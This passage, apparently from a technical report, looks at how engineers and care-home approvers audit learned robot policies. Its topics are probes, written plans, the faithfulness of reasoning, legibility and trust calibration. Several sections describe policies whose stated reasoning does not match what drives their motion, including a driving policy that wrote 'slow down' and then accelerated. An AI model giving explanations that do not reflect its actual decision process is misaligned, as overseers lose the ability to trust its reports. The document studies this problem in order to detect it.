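Linear probes could still accurately recover the newly requested object from the policies' features. Suppose the resident's robot has taken her mug from the same place every morning for months, and today she asks it to take the glass. A probe might output "glass" while the arm reaches for the mug. If the manufacturer used that probe to log the robot's intentions, the log would be wrong in cases like this one, which are the cases an investigator cares about.

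The words do have some influence. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on one set of tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On a set in which the same scene allowed several different tasks, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Policies seem to rely more on language when the scene alone doesn't make the task clear, and Grant and colleagues found the same pattern.

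*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) moved the target object and blocked different routes that information takes through π0.5. The unmodified policy reached the moved target in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the parts of the image that match the object's name reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action raised it to 64. So π0.5 did use the target's location, but a shortcut from familiar words to familiar motions usually overrode it. With the objects in their original places, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 runs when the shortcut was blocked, so tests in familiar scenes would not reveal the problem.

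In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions often made π0.5 carry out another task from its training. A reading of its internal features correctly identified that task in 34 of 45 cases, while a guess based on the instruction's wording was right in 22. Although this reading was wrong about a quarter of the time, internal readings can help predict behaviour if engineers choose them by how well they match the robot's actions rather than its instructions.

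If an intervention at one place in the network changes the behaviour, that doesn't show the fault began there, as *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) points out about a test of GR00T N1.7. Turning down a radio reduces its hiss even when the fault is in the aerial. The same caution applies to a safety argument based on the hand-distance probe. To show that the policy uses the distance, engineers would have to alter that value inside the network and check that the arm keeps farther away or comes closer as expected. They would have to do this in many scenes, because the policy may rely on a shortcut in some of them.

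### Plans written in words

In embodied chain of thought, a policy generates text before each action. The text typically restates the task, lists a plan, names the current subtask, gives a short movement command, and lists visible objects and their positions in the image. The table-clearing robot might generate "Clear the table. Pick up the mug, then the plate. Now pick up the mug. Move left and down."

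Generating the reasoning text takes time. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 5.0 seconds per step on one graphics processor in simulation and 5.6 seconds on a real arm. The resident's hand, moving at 0.2 m/s, would travel about a metre in that time.

Most of the text barely changes from one step to the next (on average, only 8.4% of the plan does), so Duan and colleagues reuse old text and generate the parts in parallel. In their fastest version, the robot outputs its motion immediately and updates the text in the background. This cuts the delay to about 0.7 s on both the simulated and the real arm. In simulation, this version succeeded in 77.5% of runs, compared with 70.3% for the original method.

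The faster version is more practical but harder to audit. Each motion depends on text written earlier, and the resident's hand may have moved 14 cm in the 0.7 s since then. The newest text in the log may also have appeared after the robot chose its motion. An investigator would need a record of which text each action used.

### Changing the plan to see whether the motion follows

A readable plan is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithfulness from usefulness. Generating text may improve the robot's performance even if the text doesn't describe how it chose its motion. They write a policy that generates text $z$ and then an action $a$ from an observation $o$ as

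$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o).$$

The last factor contains both $z$ and $o$, so the motion can depend on the text, on the camera image directly, or on both.

In a fully faithful policy, the image would affect the motion only through the text. Engineers can test this by editing the text. Suppose there is a mug on each side of the plate and the policy writes "Move left to the mug." They change "left" to "right", keep the image the same, and let the policy generate the action. If the arm goes right in 95 of 100 such scenes, the text largely controls the choice. If it still goes left in 90 of them, the text has little effect on the motion. They should also reword the plan without changing its meaning, to check that the arm isn't just reacting to unfamiliar text.

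Altering the written plan is a limited test, because the altered plan may conflict with the image in ways that plans in the training data never did. A policy might follow its text in normal scenes and ignore it when the two disagree, or the reverse. Engineers can instead change the image. If the robot writes that it is waiting because a hand is near the mug, they can remove the hand from the image and see whether the robot stops giving that reason and stops waiting.

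Foutter and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, studied this problem in driving, where a policy outputs a path instead of arm motions. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, an open-source driving VLA, on 200 scenes. Developers trained one version to imitate recorded drives, then improved the other with reinforcement learning, which rewards better results. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning matched the scene.

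The improved version often predicted the car's path better even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Its steering improved most reliably when its reasoning also improved, so the two were at least somewhat related. The comparison is small, but it is a reason not to treat better performance as evidence of more truthful explanations.

### Why consistent text is not enough

Interventions are hard to use as a training signal, so Foutter and colleagues train for consistency instead. They divide the reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a stated manoeuvre, and check five links:

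- the camera image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the stated manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the predicted path
- the justification and the predicted path

The reasoning counts as consistent only if all five links pass. To check them at scale, the researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%.

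The researchers used Pinocchio's scores as an extra reward when training a driving policy on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Path error is the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path, shown relative to the error of the policy trained only to reduce this distance.

| Training | All five links consistent | Path error |
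|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | +47% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | baseline |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 57.5% | +3% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | +4% |

Pinocchio therefore made the text considerably more consistent with a small loss of accuracy. But nearly four in ten explanations still failed at least one check. Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio's training and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from fitting quirks in Gemini's labelling.

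In a harder test, the team used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The policy trained with Pinocchio produced an appropriate reason and a matching response in 7.6% of them, and Alpamayo did so in 4.6%. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about five scenes versus three. In one scene, a policy trained only for path accuracy generated reasoning that it should slow down, but then sped up.

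A policy whose motion follows from its text can't write "slow down" and accelerate, so consistency between text and motion is necessary for faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues prove this for an error-free checker. They also explain that consistency isn't sufficient, because the policy can compute its motion directly from the image and separately generate text that fits.

Two hypothetical table-clearing robots both write "Her hand is near the mug, so I will wait" and then wait in 100 test scenes. In one robot, the sentence causes the waiting. In the other, the image stops the arm directly, without going through the sentence, whenever the resident's blue sleeve is visible. The two logs are identical and pass all five checks. When she rolls up her sleeves on a hot day, the second robot writes the same sentence but reaches for the mug. Engineers could have exposed the difference earlier by changing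 the sentence in a test scene to "The mug is free, so I will take it". The first robot would have moved, and the second would have stayed still.

### Checking the motion against the plan at run time

Even if a robot's plan doesn't explain its motion, the robot can check that the two match before it moves. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, called SEAL, for a version of π0 that writes its plans. The paper also uses the word "faithfulness", but to mean that the motion achieves what the plan describes, whether or not the plan caused the motion.

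Suppose the plan is "pick up the mug". The policy generates up to ten motion sequences, and a simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o, a separate vision-language model, checks the first image of the run and the predicted final image against the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

This fits the way the policy usually failed. On familiar tasks, its written plans were correct, and it failed mostly because the arm did something else, such as grasping the cream cheese instead of the soup. With the check, it succeeded in 94% to 97% of simulated runs on these tasks. When the researchers changed the background and camera position, it succeeded in only 45% of runs, still more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method.

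All of these results come from simulation, and the predictions were unusually accurate because they came from copies of the same simulator. A real robot would need a learned world model, with the errors described earlier, or a detailed digital copy of the room. The check took about 0.35 s with ten candidates, and it can't help if none of them is good. Wu and colleagues also note that GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object.

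For an approver, the main weakness is that the verifier checks only where the motion is predicted to end, so it would accept the earlier swing past the resident's face. Checking the whole path against a distance limit would catch this, but the robot would then need a measurement of where her face is.

A written plan could still be useful if other software enforced it. If the robot writes "move the mug to the tray", a filter could stop the arm whenever it leaves the region around the mug, the tray and the space between them. The plan would then limit the motion even if it had no role in producing it. The modular guardrail described earlier could also assess the plan.

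### When written reasoning helps the robot

Manufacturers are more likely to keep written reasoning if it also improves performance, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' tests, policies that wrote plans handled reworded instructions and new combinations of familiar tasks much better. A text plan can divide an unfamiliar request into steps the policy has already learned.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested which parts of a policy's written reasoning improve its performance. Without any reasoning, the policy succeeded in 19.0% of a difficult set of simulated tasks. Adding the goal, plan, subtask or explanation alone lowered this by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. Adding a description of the next movement raised it by 4.1 points, and adding the gripper's path through the image raised it by 4.8. All the parts together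 raised it by 8.2. The reasons a care home manager would most like to read therefore did little to improve control unless the text also described the motion.

In one study, generating long text before every action became less reliable as the training data grew, because errors in the text carried over into the motion. Success on familiar tasks fell from 1.0 point above the starting level with one collection of automatically labelled data to 3.6 points below it with four.

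The ERVLA policy learns from written reasoning during training but can act without producing any. It succeeded in 86.9% of runs on a robustness test, compared with 70.8% for a version that never learned from reasoning. On real robot arms, ERVLA and π0.5 performed similarly overall (55% and 53%), but ERVLA did better when instructions referred to objects indirectly (42% against 31%). An older policy that writes its reasoning before each action scored 24%, though it also differs from ERVLA in many other ways.

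This is awkward for an approver because the best way to benefit from written reasoning may be to omit it while the robot is working, and then there would be no reasoning to log or check. A manufacturer could have the policy generate an explanation afterwards, but that explanation would not have influenced the motion.

### What a forced readable stage would restore

None of these methods provides a full module boundary, because the policy can act without using the value that engineers read.

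| Readable value | When engineers fix its meaning | Whether the motion has to depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading | After training | No |
| Written plan | Through the training text | No, if the policy also acts on the image |
| Module boundary | Before building the next part | Yes, if the next part has no other source |

In the classical robot, the planner has no camera, so if an engineer changes the reported distance between the forearm and the mug from 0.25 m to 0.10 m, the planner has to use 0.10 m. A developer could divide a learned policy in a similar way. One network would convert the images and the request into a short list containing, for example, the next step and the positions of the mug, the tray and the forearm. A second network would receive only this list and the joint readings, and would output the motion.

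Engineers could then compare the list with measured positions. They could also test the second network without cameras or people. For example, a grid with 2 cm spacing over a space 60 cm wide, 60 cm deep and 20 cm high has about 9,000 forearm positions. A computer could try all of them for each mug position and flag every motion that comes too close to the forearm. Nobody can test a policy this thoroughly if it acts directly on images, because there are far too many possible images.

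Such a stage might make the robot much less skilled, as it did in the 2015 grasping experiments described earlier. Generating text would also add delay, although a short list of numbers might add very little.

A forced stage also passes its mistakes on. A faithful plan makes the robot's behaviour easier to check, but the plan can still be wrong. *In-Context VLA* (2026) describes a policy whose fluent reasoning often didn't match the scene and then sent the arm the wrong way. Similarly, if the first network leaves the resident's forearm off the list, the second has no way to avoid it, whereas a policy with access to the image might have stopped.

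The list may also become harder to interpret than it looks. If the developer trains both networks together only for task success, the first might learn to encode which way the mug's handle points in the third decimal place of the mug's position, while the numbers still look like ordinary coordinates. To prevent this, engineers could train the first network against measured positions, keep it fixed while they train the second, and round each position to the nearest centimetre.

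As a compromise, similar to the factory's insertion controller, engineers could give the second network a small image of the mug as well as the list. But the image might also show part of the resident's hand, so they would again have to change the listed forearm position in many scenes to find out how closely the robot's arm follows it.

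## Whether people can anticipate the robot and trust it to the right degree

Whether the robot runs on a classical planner or a VLA, the resident at the table has to judge it by how it moves, any lights or sounds it makes, and what it did yesterday. Her judgement affects her safety because she uses it to decide where to put her hand. If she trusts the robot too much, she may reach without looking.

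### Predictable and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) separated two properties that engineers had often treated as one. Predictability, in the sense introduced earlier, assumes that the observer knows the robot's goal. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently from the first part of the motion.

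It is easy to assume that predictable motion must also be legible, but the two can conflict. Dragan and colleagues model an observer who expects the robot to be efficient, which means keeping some cost $C$ low, such as the length of the path $\xi$. The observer considers costlier paths possible but exponentially less likely:

$$P(\xi) \propto e^{-C[\xi]}.$$

Suppose a mug and a glass stand 20 cm apart, and the gripper starts 50 cm back, opposite the point midway between them. The resident considers both objects equally likely targets, and each extra 5 cm makes a path less likely by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. If we count only the shortest remaining path to each object, she should believe that the gripper is going to the mug with probability

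$$P(\text{mug}) = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{mug}}/5}}{e^{-d_{\text{mug}}/5} + e^{-d_{\text{glass}}/5}},$$

where $d$ is the gripper's current distance from each object in centimetres. Halfway along a straight line to the mug, the gripper is 25.5 cm from the mug and 29.2 cm from the glass, which gives 68%. If it swings 10 cm farther out on the mug's side, the distances are 25.5 and 35.4 cm, and the probability rises to 88%. But the detour makes the whole path 3.7 cm longer, so the resident would consider it only about half as likely as the straight path if she knew the goal. The swing makes the motion more legible and less predictable.

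Making the motion legible may also make it less safe. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, point out that a legible path bends away from the objects the robot is not reaching for, even when this takes it closer to an obstacle. The resident's forearm lies beside the mug, on the side away from the glass, so a robot reaching for the mug would make its goal clearer by swinging towards her arm. A distance or speed limit therefore has to take priority over legibility.

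### How observers judged the motion

To test the model, the researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a moving dot, a two-armed research robot called HERB, or a person reached towards one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated how well the two matched from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal.

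The model's predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average for matching expectations. People recognised the goal sooner and more reliably with the legible paths. Their average score for speed and accuracy was 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were small, each explaining about 2% of the variation between responses.

HERB was an exception, because people did not find its straight path any more expected than its curved one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, they got five different answers. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. An engineer therefore can't assume that a resident will expect the arm's most efficient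 path, or that two residents will expect the same one.

Exaggerating the robot's motion also stops helping beyond a certain point. In another experiment, with 297 usable responses, legibility rose as the path departed further from the expected one and then levelled off. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 people only the first half of the motion. Moderate exaggeration led to more confident, correct answers than either a straight path or the most extreme curve. With the extreme curve, people were more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

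These participants only watched, but in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), people worked with a robot and collaborated more fluently when its motion was legible than when it was predictable. Motion planned only to reach the goal could harm coordination. At the table, whether legibility or predictability matters more probably depends on who chose the goal. If the resident has just asked the robot to take her mug, she knows where the robot is going and needs it to move as she expects. If the robot is choosing what to clear next while she eats, she needs to see early which object it has chosen.

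### An average that can hide a lunge

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose a score for predictability that works for any robot, however its developers built the software:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{N} \log p_H(\xi_{0:N} \mid g^*, s).$$

Here $p_H$ is the probability that a human observer would assign to the robot's motion $\xi$ over $N$ steps, given the actual goal $g^*$ and the situation $s$. The score is the average log-probability per step. A higher score means the motion was closer to what the observer expected.

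Suppose a reach takes 10 seconds, divided into 100 steps, and the resident gives each step a probability of 0.8. The score is $\ln 0.8$, or −0.22. Now replace one step with a lunge that she would have given a probability of 0.001. At full speed, the gripper travels 10 cm in that tenth of a second. The score becomes

$$\frac{99 \ln 0.8 + \ln 0.001}{100} = -0.29.$$

A robot that never lunges but is slightly less expected at every step, with a probability of 0.75, also scores −0.29. If the reach had 1,000 steps, the lunge would lower the score only to −0.23. An approver should therefore also ask for the score of the least expected step, which is −6.9 for the lunge. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, and they want evaluators to report rare and extreme behaviour as well as the average.

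Their legibility score is an average of the probability that the observer gives to the correct goal, with more weight on the early part of the motion:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{leg}} = \frac{\int_0^T w(t)\, p_H(g^* \mid \xi_{[0,t]}, s)\, dt}{\int_0^T w(t)\, dt}.$$

Suppose we check the resident's belief in the correct goal at four moments, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the values are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the score is 0.64. If the robot takes a clearer path and the values are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, the score is 0.85.

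Both scores depend on $p_H$, which nobody can measure directly. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations of the motion people would choose and fitting a model to them. Evaluators can then adjust the model by recording when people interrupt the robot. Suppose half of the carers' demonstrations pass in front of the resident and half pass behind the teapot. Carers then interrupt the robot on 60% of runs along the first path and 10% along the second. Multiplying each path's half by its share of uninterrupted runs gives 0.20 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 31% and 69%.

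This adjustment mixes expectation with preference, because a carer may interrupt a motion that she fully expected but didn't like. The demonstrations are also imperfect, because the way a person would clear the table may differ from what she expects of a robot. Some people expected HERB to do things they would hardly do themselves, such as moving one joint at a time. Pagliarani and colleagues call both estimates proxies and recommend checking them against how accurately new participants anticipate the motion, how often it surprises them and how often they intervene.

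Simpler measures avoid modelling the observer but can mislead. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025) measures predictability by how smooth the motion is and legibility by how gently it curves. The straight path to the mug would therefore score as more legible than the swing, although the swing makes the goal clearer in the observer model above. A smooth, gently curving pass 2 cm from the resident's face could score well on both measures.

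### Adjusting the motion of a learned policy

Engineers can make a modular robot's motion more legible by changing the cost that its planner minimises, but an end-to-end policy has no such cost to edit. A policy that learned from teleoperated recordings may pick up some human habits of movement. However, a diffusion or flow-matching policy can also respond differently to the same scene, so a resident who has seen the arm pass to the left of a vase fifty times cannot tell when it will pass to the right.

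Some developers build legibility into the generative model. *Legibility Diffuser*, described in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), steers a diffusion model towards clearer motion. Engineers must set the steering strength by hand, and the method does not account for how ambiguous the scene is. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the problem as reaching one of a finite set of target positions while letting an observer rule out the others as early as possible. A VLA that accepts any spoken request has no such set, so something else would first have to identify the objects it might be reaching for.

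When a person and a robot share control, the robot may have no goal of its own. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the robot's motion should then show which goal it thinks the person has, and that how much control it takes should show how confident it is. A remote operator could then notice a wrong guess before the arm acts on it.

Engineers can also adjust a trained policy. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) changed how high a version of OpenVLA carries objects in simulation. They kept the model's 7 billion parameters fixed and trained an add-on with 8 to 384 parameters. They rewarded carrying a bowl higher on two tasks while still succeeding at least 90% of the time.

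With 256 parameters and an evolutionary search, which tries many small variations and keeps the best, the robot carried the bowl about 120 to 135 mm higher on the two training tasks and succeeded in 92% of runs. On a third task, placing it on the stove, the robot carried the bowl 74 mm higher and succeeded in 80% of runs. But its average success on all eight tasks outside the training set fell from 96% to 24%.

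Scaling the change down recovered much of the lost ability. An add-on of the same size, trained by reinforcement learning, raised the bowl by an average of 65 mm, but success on the other tasks was 54%. At 60% strength, it still raised the bowl by 32 mm, and success on the other tasks was 93%. Adding the word "high" to the instruction raised the bowl by only about 2 mm. Tcheng and Zhu also tried holding the activity of neurons associated with "up" at a fixed level, as Häon and colleagues had done. The weaker of two settings slightly lowered the bowl on the training tasks, and at the stronger one the policy almost never succeeded.

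The experiment measured height and task success, but not whether people would find the new motion easier to anticipate. Carrying a cup higher might help it clear the teapot but would also bring it closer to a seated person's face. After an adjustment like this, an approver would have to repeat the tests on every task, including those the developer didn't mean to change.

Studies of people anticipating or working beside learned policies appear to be few, and the legibility experiments described above used planned motion. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had studied the performance of general-purpose robot models with novices. An approver may therefore need to run a small study with residents. With the arm behind a transparent screen, testers could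 pause it at random moments and ask each resident to point to where it is going. If 30 residents all answer correctly, then by the rule of three, up to 10% of similar people could still get it wrong.

Lights, sounds or a projected path can help when the motion is ambiguous. A classical planner can display its whole trajectory because it has already computed it, but a VLA has only its current action chunk, which may cover at most 13 cm of motion. Readings of the VLA's goal from inside the network can be wrong about a quarter of the time, as the previous section described, and a light that points to the wrong mug could be worse than no light. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that such cues should add to motion that people can already follow instead of making up for motion they can't.

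They also cite evidence that close, fast approaches can startle people. A resident who jumps while holding hot tea may scald herself even if the robot never touches her. The arm may therefore have to move more slowly near her than the contact-force limits require.

### Trust that matches the robot's ability

Anticipating a robot's next motion is different from judging how far to rely on it. In *Trust in Automation*, a widely used account from 2004, John Lee and Katrina See describe calibrated trust as trust that matches what a system can do. They also describe resolution, which is how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability, and specificity, which is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function and moment.

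Suppose the robot moves empty mugs without trouble in 95% of tasks and full mugs in 70%. A resident who expects roughly these rates has calibrated trust. One who expects 85% for both has trust with poor resolution. Another has watched the robot handle mugs all week and assumes it can also hand her a knife safely, so her trust has poor specificity.

Pagliarani and colleagues include this match between belief and ability in a broader framework. They say a claim of trustworthiness needs evidence that physical risk stays within limits, that people can anticipate the robot, and that people's expectations fit its real abilities. They advise against combining these into a single score because a robot can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a soft, slow arm may do little harm but still leave people unsure what it will do next. The framework is a research proposal, and they have not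 yet shown that robots that meet it cause fewer injuries.

People can come to trust a robot more than its ability justifies, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the resident who stopped moving her hand out of the robot's way has seen no dangerous motion in 90 days, or 5,400 tasks. By the rule of three, dangerous motions could still occur as often as once in 1,800 tasks, or once a month. Early on, she moved her hand away in nine out of ten close passes. Now she never moves it, so her hand is in the way ten times as often, and contact is ten times as likely with the same policy. An injury rate measured while people were still cautious could therefore greatly underestimate the rate in later months.

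Pagliarani and colleagues believe that the most important case is a user who overtrusts the robot after many routine interactions, and that single-session studies miss this case. Most research on trust in robots has measured trust by questionnaire after a brief encounter.

People also form opinions before the robot has done anything. Peter Hancock and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011) that trust was most closely associated with the robot itself, especially its performance, and they updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). Pagliarani and colleagues conclude from the two papers that trust increasingly depends on attributes such as shape, personality and human likeness instead of measured performance. They also cite a caregiving study in which one brief interaction with a soft gripper significantly raised people's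 trust in robots. Some of that trust may be justified because padding reduces the force of a collision, but softness does not make a gripper less likely to spill tea.

Too little trust is also a problem. If the resident refuses to let the robot near her table, she never finds out what it does well, so her low opinion of it doesn't change. This is less dangerous than too much trust, because it leaves her with an uncleared table rather than contact she didn't expect.

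### Following a robot that has just failed

People may keep relying on a robot after seeing it fail. In an experiment at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide participants through a building, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm (*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

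The researchers managed to put people off following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, some people followed it in the wrong direction, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The participants may have known they weren't in real danger. They may also have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought the experiment required it. They were young university students, who may trust technology more than most people. These explanations make it hard to predict what would happen in a real fire. They are less reassuring in a care home, where a resident also has good reason to assume the staff wouldn't put a dangerous machine beside her.

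People's behavior around a robot may differ from what they say about it. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, in which a home robot made visible errors and then asked people to do things that were irreversible or affected someone's privacy. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but complied anyway. A survey in which residents say they are wary of the robot is therefore weak evidence that they will keep their hands away from it. Records of where they put their hands, and of how often they stop the robot or pull back, are better evidence.

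Campagna and colleagues estimated trust from this kind of behaviour while a robot arm helped people mix chemicals. They recorded how much attention each person paid to the gripper and the task, how far they moved, and how quickly they responded. They also asked participants which of two motions they trusted more, and a model predicted the answers from the recordings with 84% accuracy. These measurements could help an approver, but a high trust score isn't necessarily good. People tend to watch a machine less as they become more confident in it, so a resident who no longer looks at the gripper may be most at risk.

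The system is meant to choose motions that people trust more by changing the arm's speed, its distance from the body and how close it comes to the head. If people prefer a slower arm that stays farther away, the motion may also become safer. But because the system learns from preferences rather than dangerous events, it could increase both trust and risk if people came to prefer a fast, fluent arm.

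### What people make of performance figures

Manufacturers could help people judge a robot by publishing its test results. Sheidlower and colleagues studied how people without robotics training interpret such results. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed attention checks. The study used recordings of 16 kitchen-style tasks from published tests of three learned models. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average.

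Before each video, participants saw a picture of the robot and some combination of four details: its estimated success rate on the task, a description of how it would probably fail, its past success rate on a similar task, and a description of a failure on that similar task. Participants said how comfortable they would be with the robot doing the task in their home and how confident they were that it would succeed. They then saw the robot succeed or fail, with the outcome chosen at random in proportion to its real success rate.

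Higher success rates made people more comfortable. Success rate explained about 26% of the variation in their answers, while the amount of information explained about 1%. Descriptions of failures did not make people more comfortable, which is reasonable, because learning that a robot may drop your vase is no reason to feel better about it. Most participants considered each of the four types of information useful, from 63% for the predicted failure to 84% for the past success rate.

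Only the robot's estimate of its own success improved people's predictions of what would happen. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time, but they would have been right about 66% of the time by always predicting success. Part of the reason may be the scoring, because Sheidlower and colleagues never asked for a yes-or-no prediction and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. The researchers also presented the robot's real success rates as its own predictions, whereas a robot that had to estimate its chances on a new task would make errors.

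When participants reported the highest confidence, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%. If people feel sure of a robot that fails about one time in four, publishing an accurate success rate isn't enough to make them trust it to the right degree.

About as many participants preferred to rely on real data as on estimates, and 19 said that data from another task was useful only if the task was similar enough. In RoboColosseum, success on one task was a poor guide to success on another, so these 19 were right to be careful.

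Many people also wanted information that success rates don't cover, such as how strong and fast the robot is, how bad its failures are, whether it can recover from them and how well it works in a different room. Sheidlower and colleagues then questioned 14 people as they watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf. The arm's learned policy regularly dropped cans or failed to grasp them. One person asked whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone", and another worried about a can falling on her ceramic tiles. The manufacturer should therefore publish the rate of spills and close approaches beside the success rate, since a robot can endanger the resident even when it completes its task.

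### Explanations and reliance

An explanation can make people trust a robot more without helping them judge when to rely on it. Suppose the table-clearing robot would complete 48 of its 60 daily tasks and spill something in the other 12. The resident can allow or stop each task. The table shows possible outcomes with two kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Good tasks she allows | Bad tasks she allows | Spills a day |
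|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 8.4 |
| "I have checked the table and it is safe" | 90% | 90% | 10.8 |
| "This cup is full, and I often spill full cups" | 85% | 30% | 3.6 |

The reassuring message produces the most trust and the most spills. With the warning, she allows 74% of tasks, only slightly more than with no explanation, but she stops most of the bad ones. The reassuring message would look best in a study that measured only average trust. To distinguish the two messages, researchers have to test people on tasks the robot will do well and tasks it will do badly, and check whether people rely on it more for the first kind and less for the second.

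*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), by Sandy Huang and colleagues, comes close to this test. They showed people what a learned policy does in critical states, the few situations in which choosing the right action matters most. At the table, one might be a hand closing on the mug just as the gripper arrives. People who had seen these situations made better-informed decisions about whether to use the policy and when to take control from it. The method suits an end-to-end robot because nobody has to interpret the network. But it relies on the policy to identify its own critical states, and a policy that fails to detect a hand may not treat the situation as critical.

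Explanations after a failure can help people fix it. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), by Devleena Das and colleagues, tested explanations of why a household robot had failed to pick up and move an object. People without training were best at identifying the fault and a solution when the explanation described the surroundings and what the robot had already done. A carer who hears "I can't pick up the mug because the teapot is in the way" knows to move the teapot, but wouldn't know that from "grasp failed". The study measured whether people could identify the problem, not whether they then relied on the robot to the right degree.

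A robot can also show its limits by moving. Pagliarani and colleagues mention work on motion that expresses incapability. For example, an arm might start to lift a heavy pot, show that it can't, and put it down. Anyone watching can see this, including a visitor who hasn't read the manual.

In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn that explanations from large language models can be convincing and still be wrong, or fail to reflect how the system reached its decision. They can also be long enough to interrupt what people are doing. A resident can't change the sentence and repeat the motion, as the engineers in the previous section could, so she can't tell a faithful reason from a plausible one. Mazzola and colleagues want users to get simpler explanations than developers do. Those explanations still have to be accurate about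 when the robot fails.

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend structured first sessions in which people learn a robot's limits before using it alone. The resident could watch the robot carry mugs well, spill a full cup of cold water and stop when a carer reaches across its path, so that she learns about the spills from water instead of tea. There is little evidence yet on how long the effect of such a session lasts. Someone with dementia may not remember it the next morning, and a visiting grandchild will not have been there. The manufacturer can use these sessions to reduce mistakes, but the force limits and the backup stop have to protect people who expect the wrong thing from the robot.

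## Finding the cause of a failure and approving an updated policy

Suppose a cup is on the seated resident's left and the robot is on her right. The arm picks up the cup by reaching across her, 10 cm in front of her chest, instead of passing behind the teapot. It moves slowly and doesn't touch her, but her daughter sees it and complains. The care home manager wants to know why the robot did this and whether it will do it again with the next version of its policy.

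In a modular robot, an engineer can trace a failure back from the logged trajectory. Suppose the controller followed the planned path to within 1 cm, and the planner kept the required distance from every obstacle on its list. The list included the resident's forearms but not her torso. The detector had reported the torso, but the tracker had deleted it because it hadn't moved for a minute. The engineer puts the torso back on the list and reruns the planner on the same data. If the new path goes behind the teapot, the deletion caused the reach. The test takes a few minutes on a computer.

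An end-to-end policy has no such list to correct, so engineers have to change its inputs, internal features or training data and see whether the reach disappears.

### Replaying the moment with one thing changed

To replay a failure, engineers need the camera images, the instruction, the joint readings and the exact version of the policy. For a diffusion or flow-matching policy, they also need the random numbers that each action chunk started from. These take up less than half a kilobyte for a chunk of 16 motions with seven numbers each. The robot doesn't have to store the network's internal features, because engineers can recompute them from the other data.

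They first check that the replay reproduces the recorded motion. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete. Then they run the policy 100 times with new random numbers, change one element of the image and repeat the runs. The table shows invented results for the reach across the resident.

| Change to the recorded scene | Runs in which the arm heads across her |
|---|---|
| None | 82 of 100 |
| White cardigan recoloured blue | 80 of 100 |
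| Resident removed from the chair | 84 of 100 |
| Teapot removed | 11 of 100 |

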